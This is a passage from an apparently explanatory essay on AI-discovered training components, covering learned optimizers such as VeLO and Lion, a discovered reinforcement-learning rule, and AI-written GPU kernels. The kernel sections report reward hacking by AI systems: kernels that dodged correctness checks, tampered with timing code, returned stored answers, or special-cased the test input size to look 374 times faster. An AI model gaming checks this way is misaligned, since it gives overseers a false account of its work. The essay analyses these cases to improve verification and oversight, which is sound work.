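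| Task | Adam | NAdamW | VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 0.1225 | 0.1220 | 0.1229 |
| Reconstructing medical scans | 0.2702 | 0.2750 | 0.2804 |
| Classifying photographs | 0.0470 | 0.0470 | 0.1046 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.0165 | 0.0197 | 0.0153 |

VeLO was best only on the molecules, the one task in this family where it had failed to beat tuned Adam in the original tests. But it had the lowest loss on new photographs, so its high training loss there may not matter much. Rezk and colleagues also found that users must tune the stated number of steps. With a smaller number, VeLO reached the target for advertisements but not for molecules, and a larger number reversed this.

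Standard optimizers also fail when misused, but an engineer whose run diverges under Adam knows to try a lower learning rate and has a fair idea why it should help. VeLO has no such control, so engineers have to fix problems from outside the optimizer. When a language model of 100 million parameters diverged, Metz and colleagues traced the problem to numbers inside the model that grew without limit. Adding a tiny amount of weight decay stopped the growth. They later released VeLO in a wrapper of simple "guard rails", which combines gradients from several batches to keep long runs under 150,000 steps and can add weight decay. Thompson and Layzell had suggested a similar approach for circuits they could not fully explain.

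Learned optimizers have since come to need far less computation to train. *Celo2* (2026) reports one that beats VeLO on large tasks, including a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, after orders of magnitude less training. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, write that learned optimizers often still cannot compete with hand-designed ones, and attribute this to training them on short runs. Their method spends more of the outer loop on the later stages, where optimizers fail, and takes less than seven hours on one GPU. The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) was trained on runs of 160 steps but worked on language tasks of 100,000 steps.

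Reducing the compute needed to train an optimizer should help researchers understand optimizers as well as improve their performance. Because training one now takes seven hours, researchers could train dozens of variants to test an explanation, for example by removing one input and checking whether the schedule disappears. One such experiment with VeLO would have occupied thousands of chips for weeks.

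### Lion: a search over short programs

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for optimizers written as programs instead of neural networks, partly because programs are easier to analyse. Each candidate was a list of statements that each applied one of about 45 mathematical functions, such as a square root or a weighted average. A candidate could store two numbers per weight between steps, as AdamW does.

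The search started from AdamW and kept a population of 1,000 programs. At each step it picked two at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered a statement in the copy. The new program then replaced the oldest. Starting from AdamW mattered, because the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

Each test trained a very small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip. The final targets could be more than 10,000 times as large, so many programs improved on the small tests while getting worse on bigger ones. The researchers therefore tried promising programs on a task ten times as large, and only those that beat the baseline moved on to a task a hundred times as large. The whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days.

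The winning program had 21 statements and was readable only in the sense that every line was ordinary mathematics. It took an arcsine of the gradient, calculated a hyperbolic cosine, and set a variable to the tangent of 1.457 without ever using the result. People and software reduced it in stages:

1. Software removed the statements that could not affect the output and left 12.
2. The researchers deleted the arcsine and a clipping step, and found no loss of quality. They also removed the hyperbolic cosine, because the program overwrote its result at the next step.
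3. They noticed that three statements together divided a number by its own absolute value, which gives its sign.
4. They merged two weighted averages into one.

In the last stage, Chen, Liang and colleagues changed the program slightly by rounding the constants in the two averages to 0.9 and 1.1, which combine to 0.99. The second constant was 1.109 before rounding, and the unrounded values combine to about 0.998, which would make the average reach back over roughly 560 steps instead of 100. The published optimizer is therefore partly a human design. This does not weaken its test results, because the researchers tested the simplified version.

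They called the result Lion. With *m* for the running average of gradients, *η* for the learning rate and *λ* for the strength of weight decay, its rule is

*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*x* ← *x* − *η*(sign(*c*) + *λx*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

If a weight *x* is 0.5, with *m* = 0.02, *g* = −0.3, *η* = 0.0001 and *λ* = 1, then *c* is 0.018 − 0.03, or −0.012, and its sign is −1. The weight changes by −0.0001 × (−1 + 0.5), which raises it to 0.50005, and *m* becomes 0.0168. A gradient of −300 would change the weight by the same amount, because the update uses the sign of *c* but not its size.

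Anyone who can read the rule can test its parts. When Chen, Liang and colleagues replaced the two averages with a single one, an image model's accuracy fell from 79.46% to about 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.89%. The full rule improved another image model by about two percentage points over AdamW, and it stores one number per weight instead of two. Google has used it to train the system that predicts clicks on search ads. But it did not lower the loss of language models trained on the largest dataset, and it probably has no advantage when each step uses fewer than 64 examples.

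### The explanation came later

Readers could now see every operation in Lion, but they did not know what problem it solved or whether it would always converge. In October 2023, eight months after Lion appeared, Chen, Liu and colleagues answered much of this in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*. They proved that Lion minimizes the loss under the constraint that every weight lies between −1/*λ* and 1/*λ*.

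The constraint is visible if we rearrange the update:

*x* ← (1 − *ηλ*)*x* + *ηλ* × (−sign(*c*)/*λ*)

Each step moves the weight a small fraction *ηλ* of the way towards either 1/*λ* or −1/*λ*. In the example above, the weight of 0.5 moved 0.0001 of the way towards 1. A weight between these two limits stays there, and one that starts outside them moves back towards them. When Chen, Liu and colleagues trained an image network with *λ* = 10, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 within about 200 steps.

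It was harder to show that Lion makes progress once the weights are inside the limits, because the loss can go up as well as down along the way. The proof uses a different quantity,

*H* = loss + *a* × sum over weights of (|*m*| − *λmx*)

where *a* is a constant that is not negative, and *m* is now the average of the gradients with their signs reversed. Inside the limits, no term in the sum can be negative. In a version of Lion with infinitely small steps, *H* never rises. A quantity with this property is called a Lyapunov function, and the researchers say they found it by working backwards from the inequalities they needed, with some guesswork.

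The result is useful to engineers, who already knew from experience that Lion needs stronger weight decay than AdamW. It shows that *λ* sets a hard limit on the size of the weights, so a value that is too high will exclude the best solution. In one experiment, the final loss began to rise once *λ* passed about 0.56.

Other researchers soon extended the theory. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion approaches a solution of the constrained problem at the same rate, per step, as plain stochastic gradient descent. *Lions and Muons* (2025) shows that Lion is a form of the Frank-Wolfe method, a known way to solve constrained problems. The rearranged formula has the same form as a Frank-Wolfe step, which moves a little towards the most promising corner of the permitted region.

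The theory also covers Muon, an optimizer designed by people that updates whole matrices of weights at a time. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves that Muon with weight decay limits how much each matrix can stretch a vector. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates between Lion and Muon steps, and uses the shared theory to explain why the combination can reach solutions that Muon alone would exclude. People could reuse what they learned from a component found by search, but only after they had simplified it and found a proof.

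The theory does not explain why Lion's models often do better on new data than AdamW's. Chen, Liang and colleagues suggest that taking signs adds noise, which discourages overfitting, but this is more a plausible explanation than a derivation.

A readable rule can also mislead people about what a search has established. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports an evolutionary search that also found sign-based updates, and presents this as independent support for them. The result is encouraging, but people who already know about Lion may build a search space that makes such rules easy to find. The evolved rule also relies more on recent gradients than Adam does. The paper acknowledges that this may simply suit the 500-step runs used to score candidates. Short tests similarly favoured wide cells in architecture search.

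### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards. A learning rule uses that experience to update the agent's policy, which sets the probability of each action. The rule usually updates some predictions too. In most hand-written rules, a person chooses what the agent predicts, such as the total reward it can expect from its current position.

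Short programs are harder to find in reinforcement learning. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls Lion interpretable but notes that one search for it required evaluating about 30,000 programs. In reinforcement learning, each evaluation usually needs a computationally intensive simulation, and different programs are hard to run in parallel on one GPU. The paper therefore left this kind of search out of its experiments.

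Researchers at Google DeepMind used a neural network instead. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues asked whether a search could find alternatives to basic concepts such as expected reward. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues returned to the question on a much larger scale. A population of agents learned in many complex environments, and an outer loop used their accumulated experience to improve the rule that updated the agents. The rule updated both their policy and their predictions, and the researchers did not specify what the predictions should mean.

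*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that one version, Disco57, scored 13.86 on the Atari video games, above every earlier hand-designed rule. This score is an average over the middle half of the normalized scores, which limits the influence of extreme games. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of environments that were not used to discover it. These tests are more informative, since the search could have adapted the rule to the Atari games. The search found a second, stronger version, Disco103, using a more varied set of environments.

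Farquhar and colleagues also examined what the agents had learned to predict. The predictions carried information about events some way ahead, including large rewards and the future entropy of the policy, which measures how undecided the agent will be about its actions. So the search had found useful quantities that differ from the usual expected reward. But this does not explain how the rule uses the predictions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could link a state of their optimizer's memory to a particular change in its steps. A comparable account of the reinforcement learning rule would have to show which updates change when a prediction changes.

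An explanation can also come from searching for only one part of a rule. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* uses a mathematical framework in which every possible rule has theoretical guarantees, and lets a neural network supply one missing part, the drift function. The researchers studied the learned function and wrote a formula based on what they found. The resulting algorithm performed well on simulated robots. The researchers could write the formula because the search had changed only one function, whose role they already understood. The guarantees held even before anyone had examined the network.

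### A rule that affects every model

A training rule can affect more models than most components can. If a laboratory adopts an optimizer that causes a subtle defect, every model it trains could have that defect, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal it. Engineers also cannot check an optimizer against an exact specification, as they can a matrix multiplication routine, because two good optimizers normally produce different weights from the same data.

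There is solid evidence that the choice of optimizer affects the kind of solution training finds, as well as its speed. Chen, Liang and colleagues trained the same image model on the same data with AdamW and with Lion. The Lion model fitted its training data less well, with a loss of 0.75 against 0.61, but classified 77.44% of new images correctly, compared with 75.48%. When they added random noise to the weights, the Lion model's loss rose to only 1.37, while the AdamW model's rose to 3.74.

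However, nobody could have fully predicted the differences from these two optimizers' formulas, even though both are readable. An opaque rule therefore makes an existing uncertainty worse. With Lion, people can at least prove that the weights will stay within certain limits. They have no such guarantee for VeLO, and they discovered its failures on large models and long runs only by testing it.

The evidence that opacity creates a hidden danger is much weaker. The reported failures of VeLO were easy to see, since the loss diverged or the robot stood still. The main tests of Lion, VeLO and the DeepMind rule provide little evidence either way, because they measured things like loss, accuracy and game scores, which would not reveal subtle changes such as a shift in a language model's honesty.

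I also find it hard to see how an optimizer like VeLO could favour a particular bad behaviour, since it receives gradients and summary statistics, not the meaning of the training examples. A reinforcement learning rule has more scope to do so, because it responds to actions and rewards and can train an agent to make internal predictions that nobody chose. I think the reinforcement learning rule needs more scrutiny, though I base this on what is possible, not on anything observed.

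VeLO can make a model harder to oversee during training. Metz and colleagues scored the optimizer only on the loss at the end of a run, and they warn that the loss may level off or even rise before then. Much of the improvement can come in the last few steps. Developers who test a model halfway through training to catch problems early would learn less about the finished model than they would with an optimizer that improves it steadily.

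Developers could check for hidden effects by training small models on the same data, some with AdamW and some with the new rule, and comparing their behaviour as well as their loss. They would need a few random seeds for each optimizer, because two runs with the same optimizer also differ. They could also repeat the comparison with larger models, since VeLO's record suggests that a rule that behaves well on small models may not do so on models ten times as large.

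## GPU kernels written by AI

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). A simple, slow program for the same operation almost always exists already, so a new kernel can usually be checked against an exact reference, which optimizers usually lack. The new kernel only has to give the same answers faster. If checking a component can ever make it safe to use without understanding it, kernels should be the easiest case.

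### Why fast kernels are hard to read

According to *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026), a few dozen operations account for nearly all the computation in a large language model. Programmers keep rewriting these operations for new chips, number formats and workloads. A matrix multiplication takes one line in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, but the example kernel in *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) takes about 300 lines of low-level code to do the same job.

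A GPU runs tens of thousands of threads at once, all executing the same code on different slices of the data. Threads work in blocks, and each block has its own small, fast memory. The GPU's main memory is much larger and slower, so a fast kernel reads from it as rarely as possible.

Kernels usually reduce reads from main memory by tiling. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices. Each number in the result needs a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other, so a simple kernel reads about 2.1 billion numbers from main memory. If each block of threads instead copies 32-by-32 tiles into its fast memory, it can use each number 32 times before discarding it, and the kernel reads only about 67 million. But most of the code then handles copying, waiting and address arithmetic rather than the multiplication itself.

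Memory layout also makes kernels harder to understand. Threads read memory faster when neighbouring threads need numbers stored next to each other, so a kernel may store a table in an order that looks scrambled to anyone thinking in rows and columns.

Fast kernels also reorder arithmetic, which can change the result because a computer rounds after every step. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can store only multiples of 8 near 100 million. Reordered as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, the same sum gives 1. A kernel that splits a long sum among thousands of threads will therefore seldom match the reference program exactly, even when it is correct.

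The best tile size depends on the layout, and both depend on the chip. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues note in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) that the number of possible implementations grows exponentially as such choices combine. This makes kernels a natural target for automated search.

### Writing, testing and timing in a loop

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, describe a typical loop, built at the Japanese company Sakana AI:

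1. A language model translates the PyTorch program into a first working kernel. If the kernel fails to compile or gives wrong results, another model summarizes the error and the first one tries again.
2. Several models then propose eight new versions. They see up to five earlier kernels that worked, sorted from slowest to fastest, which encourages them to continue the trend.
3. Three more models read the proposals and look for compilation errors, memory errors and numerical errors. They were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time in tests, good enough to filter out many bad kernels before the slow step of compiling them.
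4. The four most promising kernels run on a real GPU, which checks their output against the reference and times them. The results go into the archive for the next round.

Other groups use the same checks to train a model. In Tehrani and colleagues' method, a kernel that fails to compile or gives a wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1/(1 + e^−(*r* − 1.8)), with *r* = 1 + speedup

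where the speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the kernel's. A correct kernel that only matches the baseline earns 0.55, and one that is twice as fast earns 0.77. After training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel at the first attempt for 77.0% of problems, up from 43.7%.

Both methods score kernels only on speed and correctness on the test inputs, so a kernel that exploits a flaw in either measurement scores as well as a good one. Training a model on these scores could also teach it to look for more flaws to exploit. The verifier in *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category for cheating, alongside compilation failures, crashes, wrong answers and valid timings.

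### Older programs that looked like mistakes

Searches have produced puzzling but correct code since the 1980s. Henry Massalin's 1987 paper *Superoptimizer* described a program that tried every short sequence of machine instructions until it found one that did a given job. One of its results computes the sign of a number *x*, which is −1, 0 or 1, without a single comparison. It uses a second number *y*, which can start at any value, and the processor's carry flag, a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction overflowed:

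1. Add *x* to itself. The carry becomes 1 if *x* was negative.
2. Subtract *y* and the carry from *y*, which leaves 0 or −1.
3. Replace *x* with 0 − *x* − carry. The carry is now 1 unless the original number was 0.
4. Add *y* and the carry to *y*.

For 7, *y* is 0 after the second step and the carry is 1 after the third, so the result is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. For −5, *y* is −1 and the carry is 1, so the result is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Few programmers would think of this sequence, but it is easy to follow once the steps are written out.

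STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken presented in 2013, replaced the exhaustive search with random changes to a program and scored each changed version by its test results and estimated speed. A separate prover could then check whether the best version gave the same output as the original on every input. For a multiplication routine used in cryptography, STOKE found code 1.6 times as fast as a standard compiler's most optimized version.

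Google DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) used reinforcement learning to build short sorting programs one instruction at a time. In a program that sorts three numbers *A*, *B* and *C*, it left out an instruction that seemed necessary to find the smallest. The instruction was unnecessary because *B* is never larger than *C* at that point, so the smaller of *A* and *B* is the smallest of all three. The new routines were added to a widely used C++ library.

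A program that only compares and moves three numbers is easy to check completely, because there are just 13 ways to order them, counting ties. A GPU kernel may take millions of numbers as input, and thousands of its threads can interfere with one another. Its developers usually try a few random inputs and accept the kernel if the answers are close enough.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI announced an early version of its system on 20 February 2025. The company tested it on KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark of 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete networks. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186. Some kernels appeared to be at least 50 times as fast as PyTorch. The company also published over 17,000 kernels that it described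 as verified.

Because the kernels were public, outsiders could test them. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that one Twitter user had examined some of them and found them bogus. Within four days of the announcement, Sakana AI had admitted that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In the statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company also apologized to readers and promised a revision. It had missed this form of cheating even though it had already caught and discarded some earlier results in which the system reused answers that PyTorch had left behind.

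For the revised paper, released in September, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. (The 3.13 is a new measurement, not a correction of February's figures.) Some of the flawed tasks had outputs so small that rounding errors could swamp them, or outputs that hardly changed when the inputs did. Kernels could pass these tasks with little of the intended computation, and some seemed to be 50 to 120 times as fast as PyTorch.

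A few such results can dominate an average. If 99 kernels are 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch and one more seems to be 100 times as fast, the average is almost 2.5. The abstract of *CUDA-L1*, which describes a different system, reported an average speedup of 19.0 on one type of GPU. A 2026 version of the paper reports an average of 2.51 and a median of 1.18.

Checking the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels also took up other researchers' time. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own results with the public archive on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers had to review the fastest supposedly correct kernel and, if it exploited the test or merely called PyTorch, reject it and review the next fastest.

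### Measuring against the hardware

A speedup depends on how slow the baseline was, so engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA compared kernels with the limits of the hardware instead. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 problems from 124 AI models, most of them with about 16 sets of input sizes. For each, they estimated the shortest time that the GPU could possibly need:

*T*_limit = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

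Adding two lists of a billion 4-byte numbers, for example, means reading 8 gigabytes and writing 4. At 8 terabytes per second, this takes at least 1.5 milliseconds, so a kernel that seems to finish in 0.1 milliseconds deserves a close look. The limit depends on the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so a kernel may occasionally beat it legitimately.

The benchmark's score for a kernel that takes time *T* is

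score = (*T*_base − *T*_limit) / [(*T* − *T*_limit) + (*T*_base − *T*_limit)]

where *T*_base is the time of an already optimized kernel. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50/(25 + 50), or 0.67. Matching the baseline gives 0.5 and reaching the limit gives 1. The PyTorch program serves only as the specification, and its speed doesn't enter the score.

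Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimize all the problems, and their checks flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common reasons were:

| Kind of cheating | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task called for | 259 | 6.4% |
| Tampering with the code that measures time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer does not count it | 100 | 2.5% |
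| Returning stored answers instead of calculating them | 67 | 1.6% |

These are only the cases that the checks caught. The largest category, the use of less precise numbers, is also the least clear-cut, because engineers often do this on purpose and the benchmark allows it in some cases if the results stay within tight limits. Changing the timing code is never legitimate, and better tests of the kernels would not prevent it, which is a reason to keep agents from accessing the evaluator.

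### A corrected baseline and hidden tests

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes two changes to the original benchmark, one of which is to turn on a PyTorch setting that lets recent NVIDIA chips multiply matrices on specialized circuits, using slightly less precise numbers. Most users would want this setting on, and it makes the baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems.

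Zhang, Yu and colleagues also added hidden tests. The original inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the hidden tests multiplied them by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. One task was the ReLU function, which changes only negative numbers. GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that checked for the original test's input size and, if it matched, returned the input unchanged. This was correct for every number between 0 and 1, and it appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel computed ReLU properly for other input sizes, so testing different sizes would not have exposed it.

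The test covered seven models from May 2026. Each model had five independent attempts per problem, with no feedback, and its fastest correct kernel counted. GPT-5.5 did best, but its average speedup fell from 1.43 under the old rules to 0.88 under the new ones, which is slower than PyTorch. The new baseline caused most of the drop. On chains of operations, the baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then reduced it to 0.85.

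The result does not rule out fast kernels written by AI. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the same chains with a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses the specialized circuits by default. Agents that can test and revise their work also do better than models making isolated attempts. Tehrani and colleagues report that their agent achieved an average speedup of 2.12 over PyTorch's compiler, though their baseline differs from the one in *KernelBench-Verified*. Models have also improved since May.

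Zhang, Yu and colleagues then audited the 453 kernels that passed all the tests and still beat the new baseline. They used two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check whether each kernel was legitimate. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers reviewed these by hand and concluded that four, or 0.9% of the 453, were hacks.

That figure counts only hacks, and more kernels are faulty. Claude alone flagged another eight, which the researchers describe as incorrect algebraic simplifications whose answers happened to fall within the tolerance. With these, at least 12 of the 453 kernels (2.6%) compute the wrong function. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34 more, mostly over unusual inputs such as infinities, where the correct behavior is debatable.

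One of the four hacks looks more like a mistake than a trick. The task was to multiply every number in a table by its column's label, process the results and average them, but the kernel used the row's label instead. The table held about a billion random numbers, so the average came out almost the same, and none of the hidden tests made the numbers less random.

A stricter audit found many more faults. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that 39.5% of the kernels in a public collection had faults that no error tolerance would allow, although the system that produced the kernels had accepted them all. The audit counts a kernel as faulty if, for example, its answers change from run to run or it fails at other input sizes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues deliberately did not test other sizes, because fixing the size in advance is a legitimate way to make a kernel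 fast. The two rates therefore partly reflect different ideas of what a kernel should do.

### How much a passed test proves

Suppose a kernel gives a wrong answer for 0.1% of inputs. The chance that *n* random tests all miss the fault is 0.999^*n*, so five tests miss it 99.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, a developer needs about 3,000 tests (ln(0.05)/ln(0.999)).

Running three thousand tests is practical for a small kernel, but the calculation holds only if the test inputs resemble those the kernel will receive in use. If every test uses a table with 1,024 columns and the fault appears only with 1,000, running more of these tests will not reveal it.

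Vu and Tan studied how much this matters in practice. They checked 2,408 kernels from public libraries, not chosen for being written by AI, and found 82 bugs, of which 76 were previously unknown. They estimate that even an ideal version of the usual comparison test could have caught only 47. The rest escape for several reasons:

- **Rare values.** One kernel should set a number to zero if it is exactly 0.5 but keeps it instead. Random inputs seldom include that exact number.
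- **Hidden inputs.** Another kernel adds its result to whatever was already in a piece of memory. During testing, that memory usually contains zeros.
- **Hidden outputs.** A third writes past the end of its own table when the table's length is not a multiple of the block size. The table itself is correct, and the test looks nowhere else.
- **Small errors.** A fourth has to recover a variance from the stored value 1/√(variance + *ε*), where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It should subtract *ε* at the end but adds it.

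When *ε* is 0.00001, a common choice, the last kernel turns a variance of 1 into 1.00002, an error well within the tolerance of most tests. But it turns a variance of 0.00001 into 0.00003, three times the right value. A stricter tolerance might expose this, but it would also reject correct kernels that add their numbers in a different order. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues made their tolerance ten times as strict, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speedup on those tasks rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because many of the rejected kernels were slow ones that add up long lists.

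### Writing down what a kernel promises

Before anyone can check a kernel thoroughly, someone has to decide what it should do. The reference program defines most of this, but not how much rounding error is acceptable, which input sizes the kernel must handle, or whether it must give exactly the same answer every time.

*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes a written contract with eight parts: a name, the operations covered, the permitted inputs, the required relation between output and reference, the tolerance, the reference, a test procedure, and a description of what a violation looks like. Veit writes three separate contracts for a well-known attention kernel. The first limits the numerical error, the second lists the permitted sizes and requires an error message for any other size, and the third requires identical output on repeated runs. A kernel can satisfy any one of these contracts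 while violating the other two.

Veit also insists that a tolerance should follow from the number format and the intended use. If a developer copies it from the error of an existing kernel, the contract only requires new kernels to be as accurate as the old one. Deriving a tolerance is harder than it sounds. Veit's own tolerance for 8-bit numbers is 0.5%, but Veit starts from a rounding error of up to 6.25% per number and doesn't fully explain why the total error is so much smaller.

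To show that a contract is useful, its author must supply a good kernel that meets it and a bad one that violates the contract but passes ordinary tests. If the contract's test procedure cannot distinguish the two kernels, the procedure is too weak. Benchmark designers could apply the same rule to their hidden tests.

### Equivalence checking and proof

Vu and Tan's tool, RACER, runs a kernel on symbols instead of numbers. If one kernel calculates (*x* + *y*)² and another *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*², the tool subtracts one formula from the other and simplifies the difference to zero, which proves that they agree for every *x* and *y*. It also treats leftover memory contents as symbols and records every address that the kernel writes to, so it detects the hidden inputs and outputs that tests miss. The tool returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" with a counterexample, or "unknown". "Unknown" is common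 with complicated formulas, and much of Vu and Tan's work went into making it rarer.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues go further with LARK, which produces proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If *S* is the PyTorch program and *K* the kernel, the theorem says that

for every permitted input *x*, *K* finishes without a fault and *K*(*x*) = *S*(*x*)

AI agents write the proof by dividing the kernel into segments and showing that each segment matches part of the PyTorch program. Lean rejects any faulty step, so people don't have to trust the agents. They still have to trust the description of the GPU, the meaning assigned to each instruction and the formal version of the task, but they can review these once, before any kernel exists.

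In the 300-line matrix multiplication, threads copy a tile into shared memory, use it and then overwrite it with the next. Without one particular line that makes them wait for one another, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower one is still reading. On a given GPU the threads may always finish in a safe order, so the faulty kernel can pass every test. LARK cannot prove that version correct, and the failed proof identifies two colliding threads and the memory cell where they collide.

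In Zhang, Nie and colleagues' experiments, agents completed proofs for 10 of 12 single-operation kernels and all five kernels for short chains of operations. They also completed proofs for nine of ten kernels picked at random from popular software for running language models, and found a real timing bug in the tenth. A talk at the 2026 programming-languages conference PLDI presented verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks, written almost entirely by AI agents. Proof used to take far too much work for code that developers replace every few months. That work would be much less of an obstacle if agents can write the proofs as well as the kernels.

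The language model must not determine what the theorem is about. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) criticizes an approach in which a model translates the kernel into the prover's language. If the translation is wrong, the proof may be valid, but for a different program.

### Where rounding gets in the way

RACER and LARK both avoid the problem of reordered sums by assuming exact arithmetic, in which the order of a sum doesn't affect its result and no tolerance is needed. But the proof then doesn't cover rounding errors, which can make a kernel useless on a real chip even if it is correct in exact arithmetic.

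In one of its kernels, GPT-5.5 computed the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average, a formula that needs only one pass through the data. For the numbers 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002, the true variance is about 0.67. Both quantities in the subtraction are close to 100 million, where 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so a kernel that uses this formula can only return a multiple of 8, such as 0. GPT-5.5's kernel would pass a correctness proof in exact arithmetic, but it failed the hidden tests in *KernelBench-Verified* when they multiplied the inputs by 3.

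Proofs and tests cover different faults, and developers need both. Researchers are trying to extend proofs to floating-point arithmetic, the subject of *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*. Until that becomes routine, engineers have to run the kernel on real hardware to measure its numerical errors, much as they measure a finished radio chip.

### Kernels in production

Google has used AI-written kernel code to train Gemini. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to choose tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used in the training. This made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Tile sizes suit automated search because changing them should affect only speed and rounding if the rest of the kernel is correct.

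AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5% by editing code that a compiler had already optimized and that engineers rarely change by hand. The search tested candidates on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Google had the staff to check a kernel it would run on a huge scale. A developer who generates hundreds of kernels a day could not check each one this way and would need automated proofs instead.

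Deploying AI-generated kernels seems to be harder than the benchmark results suggest. Xing, Zhai and colleagues, whose *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) tests kernels on records of real traffic, write that integrating such kernels into the systems that serve language models "remains challenging".

### What a specification leaves out

If Lean confirms that a kernel computes the right function, there is little need for anyone to understand the code to check this, just as few programmers read the output of their compilers. A proof covers inputs that no reader would think of, and the missing line in the matrix multiplication shows how easily a person could overlook a fault that a proof exposes. But a proof covers only the properties mentioned in its specification.

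LARK's theorem does not cover side effects. Its model of the GPU has unlimited memory, so a kernel that writes outside its own tables can still receive a proof. RACER catches such writes, so it makes sense to use the two together. The theorem also does not cover memory use. In *KernelBench-Verified*, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch, which could crash a system that was already nearly out of memory.

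Security is harder to specify. Lin and colleagues found submissions that contained ready-made machine code disguised as text, which nobody could review by reading the source. Another kernel, from the audit of 453, stopped calculating once a running product reached zero, so its running time depended on the data. In cryptography, such timing differences can reveal a secret. They probably matter much less in a language model. None of these studies reports a kernel that leaked data or did deliberate damage, but a specification that covers only the output would allow one.

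Maintenance also depends on more than correctness. The two kernels that the auditors cleared were correct for the networks in the benchmark, but they had sizes built into their loops, 64 in one and 128 in the other. If an engineer later enlarged the network, the kernels would skip the extra numbers without raising an error. Veit's second contract would prevent this by requiring each kernel to reject any size it was not written for.

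A proof also doesn't predict speed. GPT-5.5 combined several steps after a matrix multiplication into one, which saved trips to main memory. The result ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed with 32-bit numbers, and the same strategy ran at 1.70 times with 16-bit numbers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the multiplication, which takes half as long with 16-bit numbers, so the time saved on memory trips is a larger share of the total. An engineer who knows this can guess where else the strategy will work. Otherwise, someone has to time the kernel again in each new setting, which usually takes little effort.

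Repair is also easy while the reference program exists. If a model misbehaves and engineers suspect a kernel, they can run the slow reference program in its place and see whether the problem disappears. They need to understand the reference program to do this, but not the kernel. If an AI system writes the reference too, a proof that the two programs agree doesn't show that either does what people wanted.

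## Model architectures that hide reasoning, and a measure for them

A new architecture can change what a model writes far more than replacing a slow reference program with a verified kernel does, because the architecture determines how much the model can work out before it has to write anything down. Developers oversee advanced models partly by reading the text the models produce while working, so an architecture that makes a model faster or more accurate may also leave developers with less to read.

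### Why models write out long reasoning

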